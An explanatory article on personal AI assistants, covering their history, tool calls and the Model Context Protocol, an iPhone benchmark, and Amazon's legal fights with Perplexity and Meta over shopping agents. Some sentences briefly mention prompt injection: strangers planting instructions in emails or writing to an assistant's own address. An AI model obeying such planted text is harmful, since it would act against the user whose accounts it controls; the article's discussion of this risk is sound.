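# One AI assistant for a person's whole digital life, and why integration is the hard part

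## What a single assistant for a whole digital life would be

A personal AI assistant is a software product that reads a person's email, keeps their calendar and acts in their accounts. It can answer a message, move an appointment or cancel a subscription. It runs on a model, a trained neural network that takes in text or images and generates the next reply or action. "Assistant" means the whole product built around the model, which its makers often call a personal agent. In the most ambitious version, one assistant covers everything a person does through a screen, from keeping tax records to booking the dentist. Companies now sell products on that promise. OpenAI's launch post *Introducing dots* (September 2026) advertised "always-on agents built to handle everything", and *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) described the competition with Meta's product.

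### Three meanings of "one model"

People often describe a single assistant as one model running a person's digital life. This can mean one model doing all the work, one interface to many models and programs, or one company having access to everything.

Taken literally, a single assistant for a whole digital life is one neural network that does all the thinking, with none of it handed to specialist programs. The same network reads the inbox, compares prices, chooses between two clashing appointments and writes the apology for missing the other.

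A single interface gives the user one chat window with one name, and software behind it passes each request to whichever model or program suits it. In *Why a unified chat assistant is hard* (2025), Benson argued that customers expect such a window but that the jobs behind it have conflicting needs. A general question-answerer should be neutral, while a companion needs empathy and a stored profile of the user. A research assistant has to search documents and cite them, which makes it slow to talk to. A helper inside one app must avoid breaking anything there. A workflow bot needs schedules, notifications and error handling, but hardly needs to converse. Benson advised platform companies to build one of these, then another, and work out how to switch between them.

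OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used a component called a router to choose which model answered. When the system seemed "dumber" than it should have been at launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that the router was at fault, according to a running news page titled *ChatGPT*. If Altman was right, the models could do the work, but the software connecting them sent questions to the wrong ones.

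A company with access to a person's whole digital life can read their mail, calendar, shopping history and bank balance, however many neural networks it runs. This raises concerns about the company's power and whose interests the assistant serves. Gwern (2025), in *Guardian Angels*, argued that today's chatbots serve the interests of the companies that own them, which earn their money from advertising and subscriptions. Gwern's alternative is a model that imitates one person's values and preferences, and so serves only that person.

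These arrangements can vary independently because different people control them. Engineers at the assistant's maker choose how many models to run, mainly based on cost, speed and quality. Designers choose how many windows the user sees. Access depends on the user's consent and on the mail provider, the shop and the bank, any of which can block an outside program. So a company can have access to all of a person's services and still run a dozen models. A person could also run one model on their own computer and connect it to services from twenty companies, without any intermediary company seeing all of their data.

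Better AI models would also help with some of these problems more than others. A good enough model might be neutral in one conversation and warm in the next, which would resolve some of Benson's conflicts. But a long search would still take more computing power than a quick reply. In *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), Altman says that OpenAI first offered dots only to its Pro subscribers partly because the feature needs a lot of computing power. A bank could also still refuse to give the assistant access, however good the model was.

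### The idea before 2026

Apple put the idea on film in 1987 with *Knowledge Navigator*, a video of about five minutes. In it, a professor arrives at work, checks his email, does some research and makes a video call to a colleague in Brazil, with help from an on-screen agent called Phil. The film closed a speech by Apple's chief executive, John Sculley, at Educom, a conference on computing in higher education. Dubberly (2024), the film's creative director, recalled in *Making Knowledge Navigator* a budget of $60,000 and six weeks from first meeting to first showing. Bud Colligan, who funded the film from Apple's higher-education marketing budget, wrote in Dubberly Design Office's *How the Knowledge Navigator video came about* that it "had nothing to do with our product strategy".

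Apple's 1987 film *Knowledge Navigator* assumed an intelligent agent and a network of connected services, beyond what computers of the day offered. Dubberly noted that Apple's flagship Macintosh that year came without a modem, and anyone emailing another organisation had to write out the message's route. Most of the network came before the agent. Dubberly dates the web to 1993, Skype to 2006 and the iPad to 2010, and offers two dates for the agent, Siri in 2011 and ChatGPT in 2022. In *Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video (1987)*, Willison (2024) describes coming across the film during an argument about what "agent" means and being struck by how close the newest demonstrations from AI laboratories had come to it.

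Pattie Maes, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned the idea into a research programme. Maes's 1994 article "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload" observed that computers did nothing until somebody clicked or typed, and proposed delegation instead, with person and program both starting tasks and monitoring events. Brandeis University's *Agents*, a set of lecture notes from the article, lists the two problems Maes set for the field: competence, or how an agent gets the knowledge to decide when to help, with what, and how; and trust, or how to make the user comfortable handing tasks over. Maes's prototypes sorted mail, scheduled meetings, filtered news and recommended books or music. They learned by watching the user, by taking feedback and direct instructions, and by consulting other agents.

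In *Intelligent Software*, a 1995 article for general readers, Maes predicted that the average person would have not one agent but "many alter egos" at work in different places at once. Maes wrote that researchers had spent 40 years trying to encode an agent's knowledge by hand, and had produced nothing anyone could buy because they could not write down enough common sense. Models trained on huge amounts of text have since supplied much of that general knowledge. Two of the article's closing questions are less dated: whether users should be responsible for what their agents do, and how to keep the personal information an agent collects private. In other 1995 remarks, collected by Elon University, Maes said that agents would always make mistakes, that delegating to a human also means losing some accuracy, and that trust "has to be earned, and that always takes time".

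DARPA, the US military's research agency, then funded a large-scale attempt, the Personalized Assistant that Learns programme. It started in 2003, ran for five years and cost $150 million, according to SRI's *Artificial intelligence*, and involved more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. SRI, a research institute in California, led the main project, CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes), an office assistant for email, meetings, documents and schedules. Each year, evaluators asked CALO about 150 questions of the kind an administrative assistant should be able to answer, to test how much it had learned from working with its user. The researchers also used CALO for their own work, which SRI says was partly to make sure it met requirements for privacy, security and trust.

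Siri came out of CALO. SRI's William Mark told Xconomy, in *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010), that his colleagues had drawn on both CALO's office assistant and the need for easier services on mobile phones. According to SRI's *Siri*, SRI spun the company off in 2007, Apple bought it in April 2010, and Siri appeared on the iPhone 4S in October 2011. The founders wanted a "do engine", which The Huffington Post explained would hold a conversation, then decide and act, rather than return links as a search engine does. For example, it would get a car for someone who muttered "I'm drunk take me home".

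The first Siri's abilities depended on its connections to outside services and data. In 2010 it could check a flight, send a tweet or look up a film's showing times, and Xconomy noted that it did all of this by connecting to existing web services or drawing on open databases. According to MacRumors' *A look at the history of Siri*, it worked with 42 such services, and Apple dropped many of those connections when it built Siri into the iPhone. This made Siri less useful for the tasks that relied on them, regardless of any change in how well it understood language.

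Two statements from 2025 applied the vision to current AI models, but with different meanings of "one". At an event held by the investment firm Sequoia, Altman described his ideal as a "very tiny reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context". A token is a word or a piece of one, and the context is everything a model can read at once. BusinessGhana reported that this context would include every conversation, book and email in a person's life, along with data from other sources, and would keep growing. This would literally be one model, and if OpenAI ran it, one company would also have access to everything. BusinessGhana also asked how far people should trust a large for-profit company that knew so much about them.

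The assistant Altman described was well beyond existing technology. Gwern noted that models can now take in millions of tokens, enough for whole books but far too few for a lifetime of reading, email and appointments. A trillion tokens would fill a million context windows of a million tokens each.

Google's *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant* proposed to turn the Gemini app into an assistant that understands the user's situation and can "plan and take action on your behalf, across any device". The user would have a single app, but Google was already using several agents behind it. Its research prototype Project Mariner, which works in a web browser, had become a system of agents that could handle up to ten tasks at a time, such as making bookings, buying things and doing research.

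### The working parts

All of these designs need the same few parts, and the model is only one of them. By itself, a model turns text or images into more text, so it cannot open an inbox.

The assistant acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that the model writes and other software carries out. To add a dentist's appointment, the model writes the name of an action, "create calendar event", with a title, date and time. Ordinary software reads the request, checks its form, performs the action and returns the result to the model as text, such as a confirmation or an error because the date does not exist.

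The assistant then has to send the request to the right outside service. Many services offer an API, an interface through which one program requests data or actions from another in a fixed format. A connector is software that lets an assistant use a particular service through its API. If a service has no API, or doesn't open it to outsiders, the assistant can fall back on computer use, which means reading the screen, clicking and typing as a person does. Computer use works with more services, but it can fail when a web page is redesigned.

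A connection lets an assistant act in a service, and the user's permissions determine which actions it may take there. A user might let an assistant read mail but not send it, or fill a shopping basket but not pay. Some permissions are standing, while others are given through an approval prompt, in which the assistant asks the user before it acts.

The assistant also needs a source of personal data, because training teaches a model what a lease is but not when this user's lease ends. Altman proposed keeping the user's whole life in the model's context at all times. The usual substitute is to search the person's files and messages for the few relevant items and copy those into the context. Gwern calls such retrieval a stopgap because it works poorly for facts that nobody would think to search for.

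Finally, checks compare what happened with what the user wanted. Software can refuse a payment above a set limit. The model can reread a draft before sending it. The user can review a record of the work, and Ortiz reports that OpenAI was adding a screen where people can watch, stop or redirect their dots. Integration means all the connections, permissions, credentials, data and checks that join a model to a person's services.

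These parts run in a loop. The assistant reads the request and the data it has gathered, the model selects the next step, and software carries it out. The assistant then checks the result and adds it to the data for the next round. The loop repeats until the task is finished, the assistant gives up, or it needs the user. Checking is a separate stage because an action can succeed while the task fails. For example, a clinic's website may accept a booking form that nobody at the clinic ever confirms. A proactive assistant can start work without being asked each time, with a timer or an incoming email starting the loop.

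### A refund for a television

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an announcement of 2 December 2026, lists things that a dot will do in everyday life. One is a small errand that uses every part of such an assistant. The dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The example is one sentence of advertising and reports no actual refund. The errand has seven steps when spelled out.

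1. Find the receipt. It may be in the user's email, in an account at the store or in a photograph of a slip of paper. The assistant needs the exact model of television, the price, the date and the order number.
2. Compare prices. The cheaper set has to be the same product in the same condition. A refurbished set, or a version with one letter different in its model number, would sink the claim.
3. Read the price-match policy. Stores may set a time limit, leave out sale events, or match other shops' prices but not their own later discounts.
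4. Ask the user. A useful prompt gives the store, the amount and what the assistant is about to do, so that the user can say no for a good reason.
5. Sign in to the store. This takes a password and perhaps a code sent to the user's phone. Ortiz reports that dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager, a program that stores a person's passwords.
6. File the request, through an API if the store has one for this purpose, and otherwise through a web form or a chat with customer service.
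7. Confirm that the money arrived. This may happen days later and in another company's records, those of the bank or card issuer, so the assistant has to remember to look.

OpenAI's sentence stops at the sixth step. The user cares about the seventh, since a request that the store quietly rejects is worth nothing.

In the first three steps, the assistant only reads information. A mistake there does little harm if somebody notices it before the fifth step, which is why the approval comes before that step. From the fifth step on, the assistant uses the person's identity with a business that might not accept software as a customer. The errand can involve a mail provider, a store, a password manager and a bank, besides the company that makes the assistant. Somebody has to arrange access to each of those accounts, whether the assistant runs on one neural network or five.

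A common view is that models are already capable enough for such errands, and that turning them into dependable assistants is mostly a matter of engineering and trust. Engineers have to build the integration and keep it working when a website changes or a message arrives late. Users have to trust the assistant with access to their accounts, and other companies have to let it in. The rival view is that the models themselves still fall short. They may misread a policy, lose track of a long task or obey an instruction that a stranger has planted in an email, and better connections would only let them make those mistakes in more places. If the first view is right, giving the same model better connections, data and checks should turn failed refunds into completed ones, whereas if the second is right, most of the improvement should come from putting a better model into the same product.

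## How an assistant connects to email, calendars and other accounts

The television refund involves a mailbox, a store's website and a bank record, which an assistant can reach in several ways. It can call a service's API through a connector, or operate a website through computer use. On a phone, it can use actions that apps register with the operating system. It can also have its own email address, so that people can write to it as they would to a human secretary.

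Products mix these routes. Each of OpenAI's dots can read a connected inbox and use its own cloud computer to log in to websites, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026).

### Connectors

The assistant uses a connector to send requests to a service. For example, it can search for messages from one store since October, and the service returns the matching messages as text.

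The user has to link the account first. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes how this works in ChatGPT. The user signs in on the service's own page, sees which rights ChatGPT is requesting, and agrees. The service then issues a token, a string of characters that ChatGPT's software sends with each later request. This procedure follows OAuth, a standard for granting an outside program limited rights without giving it a password. The software keeps the token out of the model's input, which makes it harder for hostile text to make the model reveal it.

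Some connectors fetch data when the user asks a question, and others keep a searchable copy. A live request returns current data, but the results depend on how well the service's own search works. OpenAI's copying connectors index the user's files and update the index every hour, so it can be slightly out of date. OpenAI also holds a second copy of the files. In October, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had retired the version of these connectors that administrators ran for a whole organisation, and pointed customers to live connections instead.

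### One tool call from start to finish

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for describing a service's tools, which are the actions a model can request. Suppose a user types "put the dentist in for Tuesday at three". The steps below for handling this request follow Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the standard's specification, but the calendar tool is invented.

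The assistant's software starts by asking the calendar service for its list of tools. The service replies with a name for each tool, a plain-language description and a schema, which sets out the fields that the tool accepts:

```json
{
  "name": "create_event",
  "description": "Add an event to the user's calendar",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "title": { "type": "string" },
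      "start": { "type": "string" },
      "minutes": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["title", "start"]
  }
}
```

The software puts this description into the model's context, next to the user's message. The model chooses the tool and fills in the fields:

```json
{
  "name": "create_event",
  "arguments": {
    "title": "Dentist",
    "start": "2026-12-08T15:00:00",
    "minutes": 30
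  }
}
```

The calendar has not changed yet. The software may now show the request to the user for approval. It then attaches the token and sends the request to the service, which checks the fields and the user's permissions and adds the event. The service returns a short text such as "Created event: Dentist, 8 December, 15:00" and a flag for success or failure. The software adds that text to the model's context, and the model generates a reply confirming that the appointment is in the calendar.

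If the call fails, the reply can help the model correct the request and try again. In one example from the Model Context Protocol specification, a travel tool rejects a departure date because it is in the past, and includes today's date in the error message. A service can also reply with a question for the user. The assistant gets the user's answer and repeats the original call with it attached.

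These checks would not catch a wrong date. If the dentist meant Tuesday of the following week, the service would still accept the request and report success.

### The Model Context Protocol in 2026

Without a common standard, each assistant needs a separate connector for each service, so five assistants and 4,000 services need 20,000 connectors. With a common protocol, each assistant and each service implements it once, for a total of 4,005 implementations. The difference grows with each new assistant or service. A sixth assistant would need 4,000 more connectors without the protocol, but only one more implementation with it.

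The sum slightly overstates the benefit of MCP, because the standard fixes the format of messages but leaves their content to each service. One store might offer a tool named "request_refund" and another might offer "open_case". A programmer would have to specify in ordinary software that both lead to a refund, whereas a model can usually work it out from the descriptions. A more capable model can therefore reduce some of the integration work.

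David Soria Parra proposed MCP to a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers, in the summer of 2024, and Anthropic released it that November. Anthropic no longer runs the protocol alone. In December 2025 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which looks after widely used open software. By then, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 90 million times a month. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) report in *Two Years of MCP Builders* that monthly downloads had passed 700 million a year later.

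Downloads are a loose measure of use, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. A count of actual tool calls also shows rapid growth. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level by August 2026. One request can produce many calls; preparing for a meeting might mean checking the calendar, then searching Slack messages and emails, then reading documents. The foundation acknowledges that its figures do not show where calls fail. Much of the traffic also has little to do with people's personal lives. At Railway, a company that hosts software, the common calls were for deploying programs and reading their logs.

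In the July 2026 version, every request carries the information needed to process it, so any of a service's machines can respond. Previously, an assistant opened a session with a service and made its calls within that session. A service running on several machines had to send each later call to the same machine or share the session's data among all of them.

For a task that takes several calls, the service can return a label, such as a shopping basket's number, which the model must include in the next call. Model Context Protocol's *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (2026) reports that the maintainers found this worked better than keeping the information in a hidden session, because the model can see the label and pass it between tools.

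The simpler design allowed some developers to finish projects they would otherwise have given up on. In *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, Willison (2026) describes making roughly a fourth attempt to connect a database tool to MCP and finally having a version worth releasing. Willison had earlier lost interest in the protocol because a model with a command line and internet access could do most of the same things more flexibly. But that arrangement is risky and needs a strong model. MCP tools are easier to audit and control, and a small model running on a laptop can use them reasonably well.

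The protocol still works better for a person at a keyboard than for an assistant working alone. In August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) said that the protocol's authorization system assumed a person would approve access in a browser, but that more and more requests came from agents whose users were absent. It also called for services to be able to notify assistants of new events, so that assistants would not have to keep checking for them. A trial version of that feature arrived in November.

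### Why a listed connector may not do the job

An assistant may offer a connector for a user's mail provider that lacks the function the user needs. When OpenAI added Apple's iCloud Mail and iCloud Calendar to ChatGPT, both connectors could look up contacts but not change them, and the launch included no separate connector for Reminders, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. A user who had connected iCloud therefore could not have ChatGPT correct a friend's phone number there. Availability can also vary with the user's plan, region, model and version of ChatGPT's interface, according to the same help page.

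Many people also have more than one account with the same provider. OpenAI lets users link several accounts in some apps, but in others they have to choose one. If the television receipt went to an old address that the user never linked, a search of the current inbox will work properly but find nothing, and the assistant may wrongly conclude that there is no receipt.

A connection that worked last month can also lapse. Access tokens usually expire quickly, so the software keeps a second credential, a refresh token, and exchanges it for new access tokens. Some services accept each refresh token only once and issue a replacement, so software that fails to save the replacement loses the connection. The user may also withdraw access or lose permission to a shared folder. With custom MCP connections, OpenAI stops the call and asks the user to sign in again if authentication fails or the permissions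 have changed. This is sensible for security, but a job scheduled overnight then has to wait until the user signs in.

Services also limit how many requests a program may make in a given period. If a program exceeds the limit, the service returns an error, often with a time to wait. OpenAI tries to stay under these limits by searching short summaries first and fetching only the few items it needs. When a service refuses a request, the software waits longer before each new attempt. Requests can still exceed the limit, because a customer's other programs may be using the same service at the same time.

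Having many tools creates another problem, because the model has to read a tool's description before it can choose that tool. If a user connects 50 services with 20 tools each, and each description takes 150 tokens, the descriptions take up 150,000 tokens before the user has typed anything. A model with a large context can hold that much, but the assistant's maker pays for the processing, and the model has to find the right tool among a thousand. The software can instead load only the tools that look relevant, but it may leave out the one the task needs. The Model Context Protocol specification also warns that two services may both offer a tool called "search", and advises assistants to add the service's name to tell them apart.

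Finally, the standards keep changing. In June 2026 OpenAI recommended a method for registering ChatGPT with a custom service's sign-in system. The next month, the Model Context Protocol maintainers declared that method obsolete, although it will keep working for now. By August ChatGPT could use the replacement, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* (2026). Assistants could have kept working throughout, but engineers at every company that used the old method now have to migrate to the new one. The maintainers report that authorization takes up more of developers' integration time than anything else.

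### Computer use

If a service has no suitable API, the assistant can fall back on computer use. The assistant's software takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, which replies with an action, such as clicking at a certain position or typing some text. The software performs the action and repeats the process with a new screenshot.

Using an account through its on-screen interface is slow and error-prone. An assistant can add a calendar event with a single tool call, but on a screen it has to open the calendar, find the right day, press a small button and fill in several boxes. A cookie notice may cover the button, or a redesign may move it. Websites change their layouts for human visitors, so nobody warns the assistant's maker. API changes can break a connector too, but services usually announce them to developers and keep the old version running for a while.

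An experiment published in June 2026 measured how much an assistant loses by working from the screen. For *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) built 26 iPhone apps that imitate familiar ones for tasks such as banking, messaging, travel and food delivery. They filled the apps with consistent records for one fictional user, Jordan Avery, so a meal ordered in the food app also appears as a charge in the bank app and a receipt in the mail app.

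The researchers then set 133 tasks, of which 27 use one app and 60 require the model to carry information across two to eight apps. In one of those 60, the model must find a Chipotle order, the matching bank charge and the emailed receipt, and write down any difference in price. The remaining 46 depend on patterns in Avery's records that are not stated in the task, such as the most common journey in the ride-hailing app.

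Each model tried the tasks in two ways. In one, it saw only a screenshot at each step. In the other, it also received a structured description of the screen, which listed up to 200 buttons, text fields and other items with their labels, current values and exact positions. A model had at most 50 steps per task. Another model judged whether each run had succeeded, and agreed with human judges on 89% of the 128 runs they checked.

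| Model | Screen alone | Screen and description | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.3% | 51.9% | +25.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.6% | 46.6% | +18.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.3% | 39.8% | +19.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.8% | 28.6% | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 26.3% | 15.8% | −10.5 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 12.8% | 10.5% | −2.3 |

The description raised the success rate of three of the models by 18 to 26 percentage points, with no change to the models. Opus gained most on the tasks about patterns in Avery's records, where its success rate rose from 9% to 54%. In one task, Opus had to order food and then post a message in a work chat. Working from the screen alone, it reached the checkout and spent its remaining steps trying to operate a small payment control. With the description, it finished both jobs in 22 steps.

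Some of the difficulty was in tapping the right spot. After about one tap in ten, Opus and Sonnet tapped again almost immediately in nearly the same place, which suggests that the first tap had missed. The models also had trouble finding and switching between apps, which Jang and colleagues found in about 70% of the 26 tasks that Opus clearly failed from the screen but passed with the description.

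The paper credits a command that opens an app directly, which some models received along with the description. That explanation does not fit Opus very well, because the paper's list of commands shows that Opus did not have that command. The labels and exact positions probably contributed more.

The description helped only the models that could handle the extra information, and it made two others worse. It added about 3,100 tokens at each step, and GPT-5.4 Mini then failed 22 of the 35 tasks it had passed from screenshots alone. On a restaurant booking, the model circled through the filter menus and lost track of the task.

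Jang and colleagues also gave Qwen3.5, the weakest of the six, MCP tools made for each app, such as one for logging a meal and one for sending money. The tasks, the judge and the step limit stayed the same. Its success rate rose from 12.8% to 24.8%, close to that of the much stronger Opus using only the screen. On the booking task, Qwen3.5 had got stuck on a filter menu and run out of steps without the tools, but it finished in 17 steps with them.

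This test comes close to separating the two views of what holds assistants back, and the results partly support both. The same model did about twice as well with a better interface, as the integration view predicts. But even the best combination failed almost half the tasks, including 63% of those that required carrying information between apps. Some of these failures are due to the step limit, since half of the stronger models' failures with the description were runs that used all 50 steps. Newer models have since replaced all those in the table, so the differences between the columns are more useful than the pass rates.

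A consumer product could not simply copy the better setup, because the screen descriptions came from an Apple testing tool that needs a Mac running developer software. Jang and colleagues treat the results with that tool as an upper bound. The test was also easier than real life because the apps ran in a simulator with data loaded in advance, so no model had to renew an expired token or deal with a company that blocked it.

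### Hooks in the phone's operating system

Phone makers can give an assistant structured access to apps without making it read the screen. On the iPhone, developers use the App Intents framework to declare an app's actions and the items they apply to, such as "reorder" and "a past order". When the user asks for something, Siri AI, Apple's assistant, finds a suitable action and the app carries it out. Since the user has usually signed in to the app already, the assistant may not need to log in. Android's counterpart, AppFunctions, lets apps offer functions to an assistant.

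Apple used to limit this to a few kinds of task, such as calendars and reminders. In November 2026 it opened a preview to every developer, giving as examples checking a delivery, booking a reservation and placing an order (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers*). Siri AI can also use what is happening on the phone. Tsai quotes the journalist Benjamin Mayo, who says that if a ride-hailing app is showing a journey in progress, the user can ask to change the address without naming the app. A web connector would not be able to detect which app was on the screen.

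This is much closer to the tools that helped Qwen3.5 than to tapping at a screenshot, but it depends on developers declaring each action. If an app declares "track my order" but not "request a refund", Siri AI has no way to request the refund. Each app is also limited to about 40 actions, according to TWiT's *Apple Unleashes Siri AI for All Apps* (2026). That is plenty for an alarm clock, but a bank would probably have to leave some actions out.

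Most people will have to wait to use the new actions. Developers can test them now, but Apple will not accept apps that use them into the App Store until spring, according to Levytam's *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (2026). Radar Digital's *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (2026) reports that the preview also has restrictions in the European Union and daily usage limits, and that heavier use will be charged for in the future.

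### An assistant with its own address

An assistant can also have its own account. People send it messages, forward things to it or copy it into a conversation, and it replies from its own address. Anyone who uses email can work with it without installing new software.

Google began testing an assistant of this kind, called CC, in December 2025. It emailed users a morning briefing based on their Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and they could email it further requests. OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses too. Keverenge reports that users will be able to copy a dot into an email thread about a meeting and have it find a time that suits everyone.

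An assistant copied into an email thread can see only that thread. This is good for privacy, but a dot that has seen only the emails cannot tell whether its user is free on Thursday. For that it needs a calendar connector, which is why CC also had access to the user's Google data. A colleague will probably accept a meeting time from somebody's assistant, but a store is likely to want a refund request from the customer's own account or email address, because it cannot tell whom an unfamiliar address represents. If anybody can write to the assistant's address, strangers can also put text in front of the model.

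### Routes for the refund

The refund needs several of these routes. The table shows the likely ones for a store that has a website but no connector.

| Step | Likely route | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find the receipt | Mail connector | It went to an account that the user has not linked |
| Compare prices | Browser | The page shows a slightly different television |
| Read the policy | Browser | The exclusions are on another page |
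| Ask the user | The assistant's own app | The user does not see the question in time |
| Sign in to the store | Browser and password manager | The store sends a code to the user's phone |
| File the request | Browser | The form has changed, or a pop-up covers the button |
| Confirm the money | Bank connection, or the bank's website | The store's email says "refunded" days before the money arrives |

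The mail connector is also useful after the assistant files the request. OpenAI lets eligible users set up a task that runs when a new Gmail message arrives, so an email from the store could prompt the assistant to check the bank. A price drop on the store's website doesn't trigger a task this way, so the assistant has to keep checking the page.

For this store, the assistant gets the receipt and perhaps the bank record through APIs, but it uses the browser for the riskier steps of signing in and filing the claim. In the iOSWorld results, models were far less reliable when they worked from the screen alone, which suggests that the riskier steps go through the less reliable route.

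The store could fix most of this by publishing an MCP tool that takes an order number and returns the amount to be refunded. The assistant would then not need to compare prices, read the policy or fill in the form. The tool would take little effort to write compared with the rest of the store's website, but it would make it very easy for customers to claim money that most of them never ask for now.

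## Which companies let outside assistants in

The store in the refund example can choose whether to publish a tool for assistants. It can also try to block an assistant that uses its ordinary website. An assistant therefore needs consent from both the user and the company that runs the service.

Advertising is one reason for a shop to refuse outside assistants. A shop that sells sponsored listings earns money when people look at its pages, but those listings don't help an assistant that has been told to buy the cheapest batteries. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) puts Amazon's advertising revenue for the previous year at $68 billion, around a tenth of the company's total. Amazon says outside agents do not threaten this business, according to the Russian trade report *Amazon не видит угрозы своему рекламному бизнесу со стороны сторонних ИИ-агентов* (Sostav.ru,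 2026).

Assistants also make fraud harder to spot. Shops and banks look for logins from unfamiliar machines and for clicks that come too fast, because thieves with stolen passwords often produce both, but an assistant working for the real customer can produce them too. Assistants also add to server load. If a million people each had an assistant check one price at one shop every hour, the shop would serve 24 million extra page views a day, and very few would lead to a sale. The shop may also face customers who deny placing an order, and it may have its own assistant to promote.

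### Amazon against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop in the user's Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). In October 2025, Amazon sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. Perplexity publicly replied that an agent has the same permissions as its user, Search Engine Journal reported.

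Amazon sued that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart. It alleged, among other things, that Comet sent private account information to Perplexity's servers. Perplexity called the suit an attempt to suppress a product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. It never took effect because the courts suspended it during Perplexity's appeal, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction.

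The appeal depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. Comet's assistant works through computer use. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and return instructions, and the browser on the user's own computer then sends the request to Amazon. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges relied on a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others, which explained that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges held that, on those facts, the user accesses the site and the assistant is a tool. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users of such a browser to criminal charges.

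The ruling is narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote, and a footnote leaves Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. Ropes & Gray's analysis mentions a precedent that should worry Perplexity. The data company hiQ Labs won a hacking-law argument against LinkedIn in the same appeals court, then lost on breach of contract, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

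Amazon has since turned to contract law as well. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon used it to accuse Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended on what those servers do, so the accusation could matter a good deal if Amazon proves it. After the filing, the case was with the trial court and no injunction was in force against Comet.

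### Amazon against Muse

Amazon asked Meta to remove the Amazon store from its assistant, Muse, and Meta declined. On the evening of 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse from the store without waiting for a court. People who sent Muse there saw a pop-up about an unauthorised agent breaching Amazon's conditions of use.

Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself, scrapes account data, and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them but not read them. The two accounts could both be true, though TechSpot found them partly contradictory. Meta can keep a password on its own systems without showing it to the model, and a shop would worry about Meta having it at all.

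Muse may also have a weaker legal defence than Comet. It runs on a virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud that holds both the agent and the user's data (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). If its browser runs there too, requests reach Amazon from Meta's computers, whereas the Perplexity ruling depended on requests coming from the user's computer. Ropes & Gray's lawyers warn that such a design could lead to a different result. Other always-on assistants could face the same problem, because an assistant that keeps working while its user's laptop is shut has to run on another computer. OpenAI's dots also use a cloud computer, and TechSpot reports that Amazon is working to block agents from OpenAI and Google.

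Amazon may yet change its policy. In November its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company might admit outside agents if they give customers a good experience, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *亚马逊不排除放行外部AI购物智能体，前提是带来优质用户体验* (2026).

### Whether a customer may send software instead

The argument for admitting assistants rests on the customer's rights. Someone who may log in and buy a kettle may ask a relative to do it, and Perplexity argues that they may also ask a program. It compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. The Ninth Circuit did not rule on that comparison, but it said that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Civil-liberties groups also asked the court to reject Amazon's reading of the hacking laws, according to the Knight First Amendment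 Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

Amazon compares assistants to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Its spokesperson said outside shopping services should "operate openly" and accept a store's refusal in the same way. Amazon also argues that assistants skip the personalised parts of its pages, so they show people products chosen without using their shopping history.

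Each comparison fits some assistants better than others. Comet acts inside an account that the customer already has, whereas a delivery app takes orders from people who may have no relationship with the restaurant. Meta plans to charge shops for sales made through Muse, which Safari does not do. Those charges would make Muse more like a delivery app and weaken any claim that it is only the customer's tool.

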